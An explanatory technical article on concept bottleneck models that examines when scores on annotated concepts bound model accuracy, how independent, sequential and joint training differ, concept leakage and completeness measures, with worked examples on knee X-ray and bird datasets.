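# Annotated versus predicted concepts as an upper bound in concept bottleneck models

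## What is being compared when a model is given annotated instead of predicted concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts a fixed list of properties, named in advance by people, from an input such as an image, then predicts a label from those predicted properties alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its present name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and traced the idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals. Those systems fell behind once neural networks that go straight from input to label became more accurate.

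A concept is a human-named property of an input, such as "bone spur present", or the answer to a fixed question about it. The annotated concepts, c, are the values that annotators recorded for an example. Researchers usually call them ground truth, although annotators make mistakes. The predicted concepts, ĉ, are the values that the model computes from the input. In ordinary use, the model's second step predicts the label from ĉ. A researcher who has annotations for the test examples can feed in c instead and score the predicted labels again. The difference between the two scores roughly indicates how much of the label error comes from wrong concept predictions, and many people read the score on annotated concepts as an upper bound on what the model could reach.

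### The two parts of the model

Koh and colleagues' medical example is grading knee osteoarthritis. The input x is an X-ray of one knee, and the label y is its Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard scale of severity from 0 to 4. According to the medical review *Osteoarthritis*, a grade 0 joint looks entirely normal. Grade 2 means definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing of the joint space, and grade 4 means very large spurs, a joint space that is much narrower or gone, and severe sclerosis (hardening) of the bone under the cartilage. Radiologists therefore grade a knee from separate findings, and these findings serve as the concepts. There are ten concepts, because five findings are each scored on the inner and outer sides of the knee: bone spurs on the thigh bone, bone spurs on the shin bone, sclerosis of the thigh bone, sclerosis of the shin bone, and joint space narrowing.

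The concept predictor g maps the X-ray to ten numbers, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those numbers to a grade, so the whole model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). Because f receives only these numbers, it cannot use any other information in the X-ray. In Koh and colleagues' version, g is a large image network and f is a small three-layer network. Their control is a black-box model that learns to predict y from x without a concept layer.

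### Three ways to train them

The training data consist of triples (xᵢ, cᵢ, yᵢ). Let L_C be the discrepancy between predicted and annotated concepts, summed over the ten concepts, and let L_Y be the discrepancy between the predicted and recorded labels. Koh and colleagues defined three training schemes.

Independent training fits each part to the annotations, separately:

g = argmin Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)

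f = argmin Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f learns from the radiologists' scores, although at test time it receives the output of g.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to what g produces:

f = argmin Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training fits both parts at once:

(f, g) = argmin Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) ]

The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a label error. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, and it reduces to training a black-box model as λ approaches zero and the concept term disappears.

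For a yes-or-no concept, g normally produces a probability, say 0.8 for a bone spur. The concept is soft if the model passes 0.8 to f, and hard if it first rounds 0.8 to 1. Researchers also use "soft" for the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* that annotations are mostly zeros and ones. As a result, f receives binary values in independent training and probabilities in the other two schemes. Replacing a predicted 0.8 with an annotated 1 therefore changes the input of f even when the prediction was right.

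Test-time intervention means replacing some predicted concept values with annotated ones and recomputing the label. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact could make such a correction by hand, but in experiments a program usually copies the value from the annotations. A fully intervened model is a trained bottleneck model with every predicted concept value replaced by its annotated value.

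### Four combinations of training and testing

Independent and sequential training differ only in whether f learns from annotated or predicted concepts. At test time, f can also receive either kind, which makes four combinations of training and test inputs.

| | f receives predicted concepts at test time | f receives annotated concepts at test time |
|---|---|---|
| f learned from annotated concepts | Independent model | Concept oracle |
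| f learned from predicted concepts | Sequential model | Fully intervened sequential model |

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "concept oracle" in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and noted that the oracle and the independent model share the same f. The independent model computes f(g(x)) on a test X-ray x, and the oracle computes f(c) on the radiologist's scores c for that X-ray. An independent model with all ten predicted concepts replaced by these scores is therefore the concept oracle, but a sequential model with all ten replaced is not, because its f has different weights.

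In an invented case with a single concept, the grade always equals the bone-spur score, and g predicts every spur score exactly one point too low. An f trained on annotated scores copies its input, so the concept oracle is always right, while the independent model grades every knee one point too low. An f trained on predicted scores adds the missing point back, so the sequential model is always right. If that same f is given the annotated scores, it still adds a point, so the fully intervened sequential model grades every knee one point too high. The annotated and predicted scores both contain complete information about the grade here, so the two failures come only from a mismatch between training and testing. A real g also confuses some knees with others, and no choice of f can undo that.

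Koh and colleagues used this mismatch to explain why, on the knee X-rays, their independent model did slightly worse than the others with predicted concepts but better with all ten annotated ones. The training procedure in *TRACE* (2026), a bottleneck model for following brain tumours on scans, is meant to prevent this mismatch. It randomly replaces predicted concepts with annotated values and penalises disagreement between the label predictions before and after the replacement.

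Moving along the top row of the table changes only the input of f, which makes it the cleanest comparison, but f could have avoided some of the independent model's extra error by adapting to g. Neither the sequential model nor the oracle has the mismatch, but comparing them changes both f and its input. A poor score in the bottom right cell is weak evidence that the concepts are inadequate, since f may only be performing badly on values unlike those it was trained on.

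Joint training fits the table only loosely. Its f learns from predicted concepts, which would put it in the bottom row next to the sequential model. But the label loss also trains g, and can pull the predicted concepts away from the annotations where that helps predict the label. The joint model therefore doesn't use the same g as the other models, so comparing it with the oracle changes f, its input and g at once. Each value of λ also gives a different joint model. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knee dataset and λ = 0.01 for a bird dataset, choosing the model with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on validation data. With λ = 0.01 on the knee dataset, replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones slightly raised the label error.

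### Why the comparison is worth making

Bottleneck models often make more label errors than black-box models, and the size of the gap does not show why. The concept list may lack a concept that the label depends on, or the concept predictor g may predict the listed concepts badly.

If a concept is missing, the developer has to add it and annotate the whole dataset for it. The alternative is a side channel, an extra path that carries information from the input to the label predictor outside the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) presents such models as the answer to the limit that the concept list sets on accuracy. However, Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that the extra path may carry the same finding as a concept, so that correcting the concept no longer has a clean effect. If the problem is in g, a longer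 concept list does not address it, but better images, more training data, or a person who checks the concept values at test time might.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept lists are normally incomplete in practice. Part of his evidence is that models that get their concepts from automated pipelines instead of annotators still tend to perform worse than black-box models. He infers that their concepts lack information present in the input. He may well be right about incompleteness in general, but it does not follow from this evidence, because a complete list with poor predictions would produce the same shortfall. Distinguishing the two explanations requires correct concept values.

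In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots and wrote the rule that assigns each robot one of two types from its body parts. A black-box model reached 88% accuracy. Using predicted concepts, a bottleneck model with the seven concepts in the rule reached 84.5%, and one with a flawed list of twelve reached 77.6%. Correcting every concept raised the first bottleneck model to 92.0%, above the black-box model, but raised the second only to 85.7%.

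The rule depended on whether a foot was pointed or flat, but the flawed concept list instead had the six specific foot types that appeared in the training data. In the test data, 40% of the robots had feet of some other type. For these robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "absent", so f cannot distinguish pointed feet from flat ones. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. Correction raised accuracy by eight points, so the model's concept predictions had also been poor, but it could not add the missing information about whether feet were pointed or flat.

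### The two standard datasets

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used a version with 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one visit. They kept 11,320 X-rays for testing, and no patient appears in both the training and the test set. Radiologists had scored 18 findings besides the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training images, which left the ten concepts described above. All ten record the degree of a finding on an ordinal scale. Two readers scored joint space narrowing, and a single reader scored each of the other findings.

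The project scored most of these findings only in participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zero for everyone else. Those zeros come from the participant's grades rather than from scoring the concept, and the concepts therefore can't distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. For this reason, Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, so the label runs from 0 to 3. They treated grading as a regression problem and reported the root mean square error in grade points.

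CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and the task is to name the species. The label error is the share of photographs that the model assigns to the wrong species. Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed, 72 used CUB and six used OAI. For each photograph in CUB, a single crowdworker marked 312 binary attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Koh and colleagues considered these marks too noisy and took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked as having black wings, every crow photograph is given that attribute. They then kept the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

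This is class-level annotation, in which every example of a class has the same concept values. OAI has instance-level annotation, with values recorded for each example, so two knees of the same grade can have different concept values. On OAI, a concept oracle gives f the scores for the particular knee, and f has to work out a grade from them. On CUB with class-level concepts, it gives f a description of the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species has a unique description, so f can identify the bird as if from a lookup table. The description also may not match the photograph, since the class-level values agree with the crowdworkers' marks for individual images in only about 82% of cases.

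## When is the score on annotated concepts really an upper bound?

The concept oracle's score splits the difference between a bottleneck model and a black-box model into two parts. If E stands for label error on the same test examples, then

E(bottleneck) − E(black box) = [E(bottleneck) − E(oracle)] + [E(oracle) − E(black box)]

The first bracket is the concept-prediction gap and the second is the missing-concept gap. The equation holds for any three numbers, because the oracle's error cancels. A badly trained oracle makes the missing-concept gap larger and the concept-prediction gap smaller by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

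Either gap can be negative. If we treat the fully corrected models as oracles, the concept-prediction gap for Skirzyński and colleagues' robots is 7.5 percentage points with the seven-concept list, and the missing-concept gap is −4.0. With the flawed list of twelve, the gaps are 8.1 and 2.3. A negative missing-concept gap only means that the annotated concepts were more useful than the image. The oracle's score is not an upper bound when the concept-prediction gap is negative, because the model does better with its own predicted concepts than the oracle does with annotated ones.

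### An example with four classes

Suppose two bits identify four equally likely classes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The annotations record both bits correctly, but the best possible guess from the image is right only 90% of the time for each bit, with independent errors. The best black-box model then names the right class 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

With both bits as concepts, the oracle scores 100%. The bottleneck model passes its two best guesses to f and scores 81%, the same as the black box. No g could do better on these images, so changing g cannot reduce the concept-prediction gap of 19 points.

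If the list contains only the first bit, the oracle has to guess the second and scores 50%. The bottleneck model also has to predict the first bit, which it gets right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) makes the same point about a missing concept in a task with three balanced binary concepts, where a model that lacks one can guess it correctly only half the time.

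Now suppose g passes f a soft score for the first bit. If the score reflects only g's confidence in that bit, it is always 0.9 or 0.1. But g can also encode its prediction of the second bit by outputting 0.91 or 0.89 in place of 0.9, and 0.11 or 0.09 in place of 0.1. Its prediction of the first bit is as accurate as before, and f can now recover both predictions, so the model scores 81%.

| Concepts passed to f | Bottleneck | Concept oracle | Black box | Concept-prediction gap | Missing-concept gap |
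|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 81% | 100% | 81% | +19 | −19 |
| First bit only | 45% | 50% | 81% | +5 | +31 |
| First bit, with the second encoded in its score | 81% | 50% | 81% | −31 | +31 |

In the last row, the two gaps cancel, so someone who compared only the bottleneck model with the black box would conclude that the list is complete, even though it is missing half of the code.

Real models also behave this way. On the knee X-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues trained joint models with a single concept and found far lower label error than for a concept oracle given the same concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that removing concepts lowered label accuracy when λ was high but left it about the same when λ was low.

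### The condition for the bound

The oracle's accuracy is an upper bound if the input provides no further information about the label once the annotated concepts are known:

P(y | c, x) = P(y | c)

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) calls this the Markovian assumption. The list with both bits satisfies it because the two bits determine the class, but the list with one bit does not, because the image still contains evidence about the other bit.

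The proof uses mutual information, I(y; c), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about y from learning c. There are two ways to break down the information that c and x jointly provide:

I(y; c, x) = I(y; c) + I(y; x | c)

I(y; c, x) = I(y; x) + I(y; c | x)

Under the condition, I(y; x | c) is zero, so the left-hand side equals I(y; c). The last term of the second line cannot be negative, so I(y; x) ≤ I(y; c). The predicted concepts ĉ = g(x) depend on the input alone, and the same argument with ĉ and x in place of x and c gives I(y; ĉ) ≤ I(y; x). Together,

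I(y; ĉ) ≤ I(y; x) ≤ I(y; c)

This is the data-processing inequality: no function of the input can contain more information about the label than the annotated concepts do.

More information does not always mean fewer errors, so comparing information is not enough to compare accuracy. If each bit in the example were readable with 88% accuracy instead of 90%, the image would provide 0.94 bits of information about the class, while the annotated first bit would provide 1. Yet the best accuracy would be 77% from the image and only 50% from the annotated bit.

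If the label depends on the image only through the concept values c, no model that predicts the label from the image can beat the best f on the annotated concepts. Someone who has only c can draw a random image from among all images with those values and run the model on it. Under this condition, the drawn image and the true label occur together exactly as often as the real image and the true label do, so the error rate is the same. The best f does at least as well as this procedure. The argument applies both to misclassified birds and to squared error in knee grades.

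The condition guarantees the bound, but the bound can also hold without it. If each bit were readable with only 70% accuracy, predictions from the image could be at most 49% accurate. An oracle with one annotated bit would still do better, at 50%, although the list would be just as incomplete. A negative missing-concept gap therefore doesn't prove that the list is complete. The robots are another example, since the rule used the seven concepts and also whether a robot had elbows, which was on neither list.

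### Why a trained label predictor can break the bound

The proof compares the best possible predictors, and the f in an experiment may be far from the best. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two binary concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The two concepts determine the label, so the condition holds. A linear f, which compares a weighted sum of concept values with a threshold, gets at most three of the four combinations right, so it scores at most 75% on annotated concepts. If g puts the label into one of its scores, the same kind of f can reach 100% on clear images.

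In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues define information in a way that allows for such limits. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it receives X. Usable information is the reduction in log loss that X makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

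If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller family, the inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues' example is an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is almost useless to a language model until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information. Predicted concepts can therefore be more usable to a particular f than annotated ones, even when they contain less information.

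Koh and colleagues found that the choice of f matters a great deal on the knee X-rays. When they replaced the three-layer network with a single linear layer, label and concept errors with predicted concepts stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less. This was also true of the independent model, so a mismatch between training and testing is not the reason. Koh and colleagues could not explain the result, but it shows that an oracle score depends on f as well as on the concept list. Training a more flexible f on the same annotations is an easy way to check whether f is causing a low score, though an f that is too flexible can overfit.

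The black box is also a trained model, and its score can fall short of what the image allows. Koh and colleagues analysed this for linear regression with d input dimensions and k concepts. They compared excess errors, meaning the error above the lowest achievable, as the number of training examples grows:

excess error of independent model / excess error of black box ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

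Here σ_Y² is the variance of the label noise and σ_C² is the variance of the concept noise. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the ratio is at most 0.1, so learning through the concepts can make much better use of the same training data. In the knee experiments, the sequential model matched the black box's performance with only about a quarter of the training data. When the black box has too little training data, the missing-concept gap shrinks and can become negative, even though the concept list hasn't changed.

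### Concept errors that no model could avoid

The 19-point concept-prediction gap in the four-class example arises entirely because the image doesn't fully determine the concepts. Suppose g is worse than it has to be and gets the first bit right only 80% of the time. The bottleneck model then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the gap grows to 28 points. A better g could remove the nine extra points but not the original 19.

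The oracle and bottleneck scores alone do not reveal this split. The black box can help if the list is complete. In that case, a g that outputs a probability for every combination of concepts gives f everything it needs to match the best possible black box:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(y | c)

The irremovable error is then the gap between the oracle and the best possible black box. An actual black box can't be better than the best one, so its gap from the oracle is an upper limit on the irremovable error. In the example, that limit is 19 points. If the black box had reached only 75%, the limit would have been 25 points.

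Most bottleneck models predict each concept separately and do not output probabilities for combinations. Havasi and colleagues point out that such a model can give substantial probability to both "fur" and "scales" even though no animal has both. They instead predict the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. On CUB with hard concepts, this raised the share of photographs with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4%, and label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. The concept list and the photographs were the same, so at least some of the original model's concept-prediction gap was error that a better g could remove.

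For the robots, the published labelling rule makes it possible to estimate the split. Each robot gets 6 points for each of five features (closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears) and 8 for pointed feet, and loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. Its type depends almost entirely on whether the total exceeds 16.5. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, at which knees are all but invisible, and g predicted them no better than chance. Assume that all feature combinations are equally common and that g gets everything except the knees right. The rule then implies the following accuracies for a model with the seven concepts:

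| Treatment of knees | Accuracy implied by the rule |
|---|---|
| f uses the annotated value | about 93% |
| f ignores knees | about 91% |
| f was fitted to annotated knees but receives random guesses | about 84% |

The first and last figures are close to the 92.0% and 84.5% that Skirzyński and colleagues measured with and without correction. On this estimate, the invisible knees account for only about two of the nine points between the first and last figures. The other seven arise because f relies on a concept that g cannot predict, and refitting f would recover them without any change to g. Skirzyński and colleagues came close to testing this when they constrained f so that its weight on knees became zero. Accuracy before correction rose significantly, and correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight.

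The same calculation helps explain the negative missing-concept gap. Even with the knees hidden, a model could reach about 91% from the image, but the black box reached 88%. The corrected model beat the black box by four points, mostly because the black box had not learned all it could. The hidden knees account for less than one point.

The size of the irremovable part also depends on what the experimenter counts as a correction. On CUB, the class-level annotations give a bird's belly colour even when the belly is out of view. Koh and colleagues corrected a concept only if the dataset marked it as visible in the photograph, because they considered correcting hidden concepts unrealistic. Their scores are therefore closer to what a model could achieve with corrections from a person looking at the same photograph, whereas a concept oracle receives all 112 values, visible or not. *What Makes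 a Gavagai?* (2026), which gives a model either the true attributes of an image or the model's own predictions of them, describes the difference as the effect of the model's "own misperception". That description fits only if the attributes can be read from the image and the model uses both sets of attributes equally well.

### Measures of completeness

Havasi and colleagues measure how far a concept list is from meeting the condition for the bound. Their completeness score is

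C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator of C is the information about the label in the annotated concepts, and the denominator is the information about the label in both the concepts and the input. The denominator is larger by I(y; x | c), which cannot be negative, so C lies between 0 and 1. C equals 1 exactly when the condition for the bound holds. In the four-class example, C is 1 with both bits on the list. With only one on the list, C is 1/1.53, or about 0.65, because the annotated bit provides one bit of information and the image adds 0.53 about the other. Encoding the second bit in the soft score leaves C at 0.65 because the formula does not use the predicted concepts.

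Even if the list of concepts is complete, g may not be able to predict them. With both bits on the list, C would still be 1 if the image showed neither. C also doesn't count a concept as missing if the image hides it. If the second bit were entirely invisible, a list with only the first bit would already have a C of 1, because the image would have nothing to add. Adding the second bit would leave C unchanged but raise the oracle from 50% to 100%. Havasi and colleagues observed this on CUB. As they added groups of concepts, completeness reached 1 before accuracy on annotated concepts peaked. They attribute this to concepts that the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly.

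Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Havasi and colleagues estimate C with a trained model. They add a side channel of unnamed binary concepts that the model learns itself. They compute the denominator from label predictions that use both the named concepts and side-channel values inferred from the image. For the numerator, a small network predicts the side-channel values from the named concepts alone. The estimate depends on how well all these networks have learned. If the side channel misses useful information in the image, the list of named concepts looks more complete than it is.

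An earlier score, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, uses accuracy instead of information:

completeness = (best accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the network − chance accuracy)

It aims to explain an already trained network. The concepts are directions in the network's internal activations, and the scores measure how strongly each input activates them. A small additional network maps the scores back to activations, which the original network's final layers then classify.

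Yeh and colleagues illustrate the completeness score with a label that depends on whether an odd or even number of independent coin flips came up heads. If a concept list omits one flip, the others predict the label no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing flip raises completeness to 1, and would also raise Havasi and colleagues' C from 0 to 1. Neither score therefore measures what fraction of the necessary concepts a list contains.

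The two scores differ on the four-class example. With chance accuracy at 25%, Yeh and colleagues' formula, applied to the predicted concepts, gives 1 for both bits and (45 − 25)/(81 − 25) = 0.36 for the first bit alone. If the soft score also encodes the second bit, the result is again 1, although the list names only one bit. The formula also measures accuracy relative to that of the black-box network. If the network had learned to use only the first bit, it would score 45%, and a list with that bit alone would count as complete. Havasi and colleagues therefore object that the concepts can miss relevant information in the input even when the value is high.

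Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, drop the labels altogether. Their model completeness error is the smallest root mean square difference between a network's outputs and anything a function could compute from the concepts extracted from it. They consider methods that compress the network's activations into concepts and then reconstruct the activations from them, and they prove that

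completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the change in the network's outputs when its final layers receive the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones. It is at least as large as the completeness error, which is the minimum over a set of functions that includes reconstruction followed by those layers. L is the largest factor by which the final layers can amplify a change in their input. In tests on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the right-hand bound was loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of that bound just before the last layer and about a tenth of it at an earlier point in the network. The left-hand bound seemed much tighter, since fitting new final layers to the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%.

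These guarantees are about how faithfully concepts reproduce a network's outputs, including its mistakes. In the four-class example, the two predicted bits determine every output of the black box, so the completeness error is zero even though the black box mislabels 19% of the images.

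## What does comparing independent, sequential and joint training show?

All three kinds of model use predicted concepts at test time, so a researcher can compare their label errors without concept annotations for the test set. Independent and sequential models share the same concept predictor g, so the difference in their errors measures how much the label predictor f gains by adapting to imperfect concept predictions. Any further gain from joint training can come from more accurate concepts or from leakage, where predicted concepts carry information about the label that the annotated concepts don't contain.

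Neither difference measures the concept-prediction gap, because neither comparison includes the concept oracle. If g's output were almost useless, all three models might do equally badly, and the differences would be close to zero.

### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues reported these errors without any test-time intervention:

| Model | OAI label error | OAI concept error | CUB label error | CUB concept error |
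|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |
| Black box, also trained on concepts | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On OAI, label errors are in grade points, and concept errors are in standard deviations because the researchers rescaled each concept to a variance of 1. The model in the last row was trained to predict the concepts as a side task, but it did not predict the label from them.

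On the knee X-rays, the independent model's label error was 0.017 higher than the sequential model's. That difference could be chance, since two standard deviations across random seeds were 0.024 for the independent model. The joint model tied with the sequential one, so letting the label loss change g did not help on this dataset.

A concept error of 0.53 means that g left about 28% of the variance in the radiologists' scores unexplained. The bottleneck models still did at least as well as the black box, perhaps because whatever makes a bone spur hard to see on an X-ray also makes the grade hard to predict. In the last row, training the black box on the concepts as a side task lowered its error from 0.441 to 0.425, most of the way to 0.418. This suggests that the annotations helped mainly as extra training material, and that forcing the prediction through ten numbers added little.

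On CUB, the error rates of the independent and sequential models differed by 0.3 percentage points. With 5,794 test photographs, each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the difference is too small to rank the two models. The joint model's error rate was 4.4 points lower than the sequential model's but 2.4 points higher than the black box's. It was 3.7 points higher than that of the black box given the same annotations, which is a fairer estimate of how much the concept layer increased error.

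With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3.4% means an average of almost four wrong values per photograph. If these mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, a model that predicted each concept separately got every concept right in 68% of photographs. The mistakes must therefore come in clusters, averaging roughly a dozen in the photographs that have any, as would happen if g took one species for another. Average concept error is a poor measure of how many photographs have such clusters, so it does not translate directly into label error. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted the wrong concepts for each CUB photograph and found that even one raised the label error by 25%.

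### What f gains by adapting to g

Suppose the label equals a single concept, y = c, and c has variance 1. The concept predictor adds random noise with variance 0.25, so ĉ = c + e. An f that learns from annotated concepts copies its input. An f that learns from predicted concepts does better to shrink its input towards the average, and the slope that minimises squared error is

slope = Cov(c, ĉ) / Var(ĉ) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

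The four combinations of training and test inputs then have these squared errors:

| | f receives predicted concepts | f receives annotated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| f learned from annotated concepts (slope 1) | 0.25 (independent) | 0 (oracle) |
| f learned from predicted concepts (slope 0.8) | 0.20 (sequential) | 0.04 (fully intervened sequential) |

The sequential model's error is 0.8ĉ − c = −0.2c + 0.8e, whose variance is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. With annotated concepts, the noise term 0.8e disappears, but the model still shrinks c by a factor of 0.8 unnecessarily, so the error variance is 0.04.

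Wrong concept values cause all of the independent model's error of 0.25, but sequential training removes only 0.05 of it. Using the difference between the two models to estimate the error from wrong concepts would therefore underestimate it by a factor of five.

The difference can even be zero. The g in this example is not as good as it could be, since multiplying its output by 0.8 would lower its own squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. A g that minimises squared error outputs the conditional mean, ĉ = E[c | x], which is the average value of c among inputs that look like x. Its remaining error is uncorrelated with its output, so Cov(c, ĉ) = Var(ĉ) and

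slope = Var(ĉ) / Var(ĉ) = 1

Independent and sequential training now produce the same f. If Var(ĉ) is 0.8, both models have an error of 0.20 with predicted concepts and zero with annotated concepts. Sequential training has no advantage in this case, even though wrong concept values cause all of the error.

The slope is also 1 under the weaker condition that E[c | ĉ] = ĉ. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that g is calibrated. For example, 80% of the knees to which g assigns a 0.8 probability of a bone spur have one. Neural networks are often overconfident, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) corrects for this by rescaling g's probabilities before fitting f. On CUB, only about one concept value in ten is "present", so Koh and colleagues gave those values about nine times as much weight in the loss to stop g from mostly predicting "absent".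 This moved g away from calibration, because the best output for a concept with a 10% chance of being present became 0.5. A sequential f therefore had miscalibration to correct, which makes the tie on CUB more surprising.

Adapting f to calibrated concept predictions can still help if f is nonlinear. Suppose that y = c² and that c varies around its conditional mean ĉ with variance 0.2. The average of c² is then ĉ² + 0.2. An f trained on annotated concepts outputs ĉ², which is too low by 0.2 on average. A sequential f can learn to add the 0.2, which lowers the mean squared error by 0.04. The three-layer f for the knee X-rays could make such corrections.

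The sequential and independent models can also differ for reasons other than adaptation. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows that soft scores from a frozen g can contain extra information about the label, which a sequential f can learn to use. The CUB comparison also changed the form of the concepts, because it trained the sequential f on raw scores and the independent f on zeros and ones.

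### Predictions on the training data are too clean

In standard sequential training, f learns from g's predictions for the same examples that g was fitted to. These predictions are usually more accurate than g's predictions for new examples, so training and testing usually still differ. Zhang and colleagues write that sequential training has no such mismatch because f learns from predicted concepts, which would be true if g made the same kinds of error on training and test examples.

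In the regression example, suppose the noise has variance 0.05 on the training data and 0.25 on the test data. The fitted slope is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and the test error is 0.229 instead of 0.20. If g has memorised its training annotations, the slope is 1 and the sequential model is identical to the independent one. A tie between the two can therefore mean that f was not trained on the errors it should have adapted to.

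This may be what happened on CUB. Koh and colleagues trained the final models to convergence on about 6,000 photographs, or 30 per species. With class-level annotations, a g that recognises the species in every training photograph also gets every training concept right. Measuring g's concept error on those photographs would test this explanation.

Statisticians avoid the problem by using out-of-fold predictions. A researcher would split the training data into, say, five parts and, for each part, train a separate g on the other four and use it to predict the concepts in that part. The researcher would then train the label predictor on these predictions and a final g on all the data. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses the same method to estimate statistical quantities from a mixture of labels and model predictions. Researchers who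 compare training schemes for concept bottleneck models do not seem to have adopted it.

With five parts, this method requires training g six times. Each temporary g also has less data than the final one, so its errors are slightly larger than the final g's would be. On OAI, all of a patient's X-rays would have to stay in the same part, because the same knee can appear at up to five visits. Fitting f on examples set aside from g's training would take less computation. However, Koh and colleagues had merged the validation photographs into the training set for the final CUB models, so none were left for this purpose.

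### What changes when the label loss reaches g

On CUB, joint training lowered the label error by 4.4 points and the concept error from 3.4% to 3.1%, or about one fewer wrong concept for every three photographs. If mistakes come a dozen at a time, about three photographs in a hundred could have gone from a dozen wrong concepts to none, which might explain more than half of the drop in label error. The averages would also fit if g corrected scattered values that hardly mattered to f and the drop in label error came from leakage.

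Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with the same λ in which f received probabilities instead of raw scores. Its label error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% with raw scores, so more than half of the advantage over the sequential model disappeared. They suspected that probabilities make the model harder to train. Raw scores also leave more room for extra information, which could explain the difference too, and the label error alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

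In another experiment, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, such as a forest path, and the researchers shuffled the places at test time. Label error was 48.2% for both the joint and independent models, 49.6% for the sequential model and 62.7% for the black box. Concept errors were again close, at 6.9% for the joint model and 7.2% for the other two. The joint model lost the advantage it had over the independent model on ordinary photographs, so some of that advantage may have depended on cues that do not carry over to new surroundings.

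The effect of joint training on concept accuracy also varies. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that it lowered concept accuracy on CUB from 96.5% to 92.4%, whereas Koh and colleagues had found a slight improvement. The difference may be partly due to the choice of λ, the weight on the concept loss. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains joint models with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes to measure how leakage grows as λ decreases.

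The clearest evidence that a joint model can gain accuracy without better concepts comes from Park and colleagues' experiments on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. They corrupted 40% of the training annotations at random:

| Model on AwA2 with 40% noise | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| Joint | 57.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model's concept values were little better than chance, yet it identified the animal correctly about 80% of the time. Its concepts were less accurate than the other model's, so they cannot explain its 40-point lead. With clean annotations, its lead was only about two points (88.8% to 86.5%), and the concept accuracies were almost the same.

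### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026
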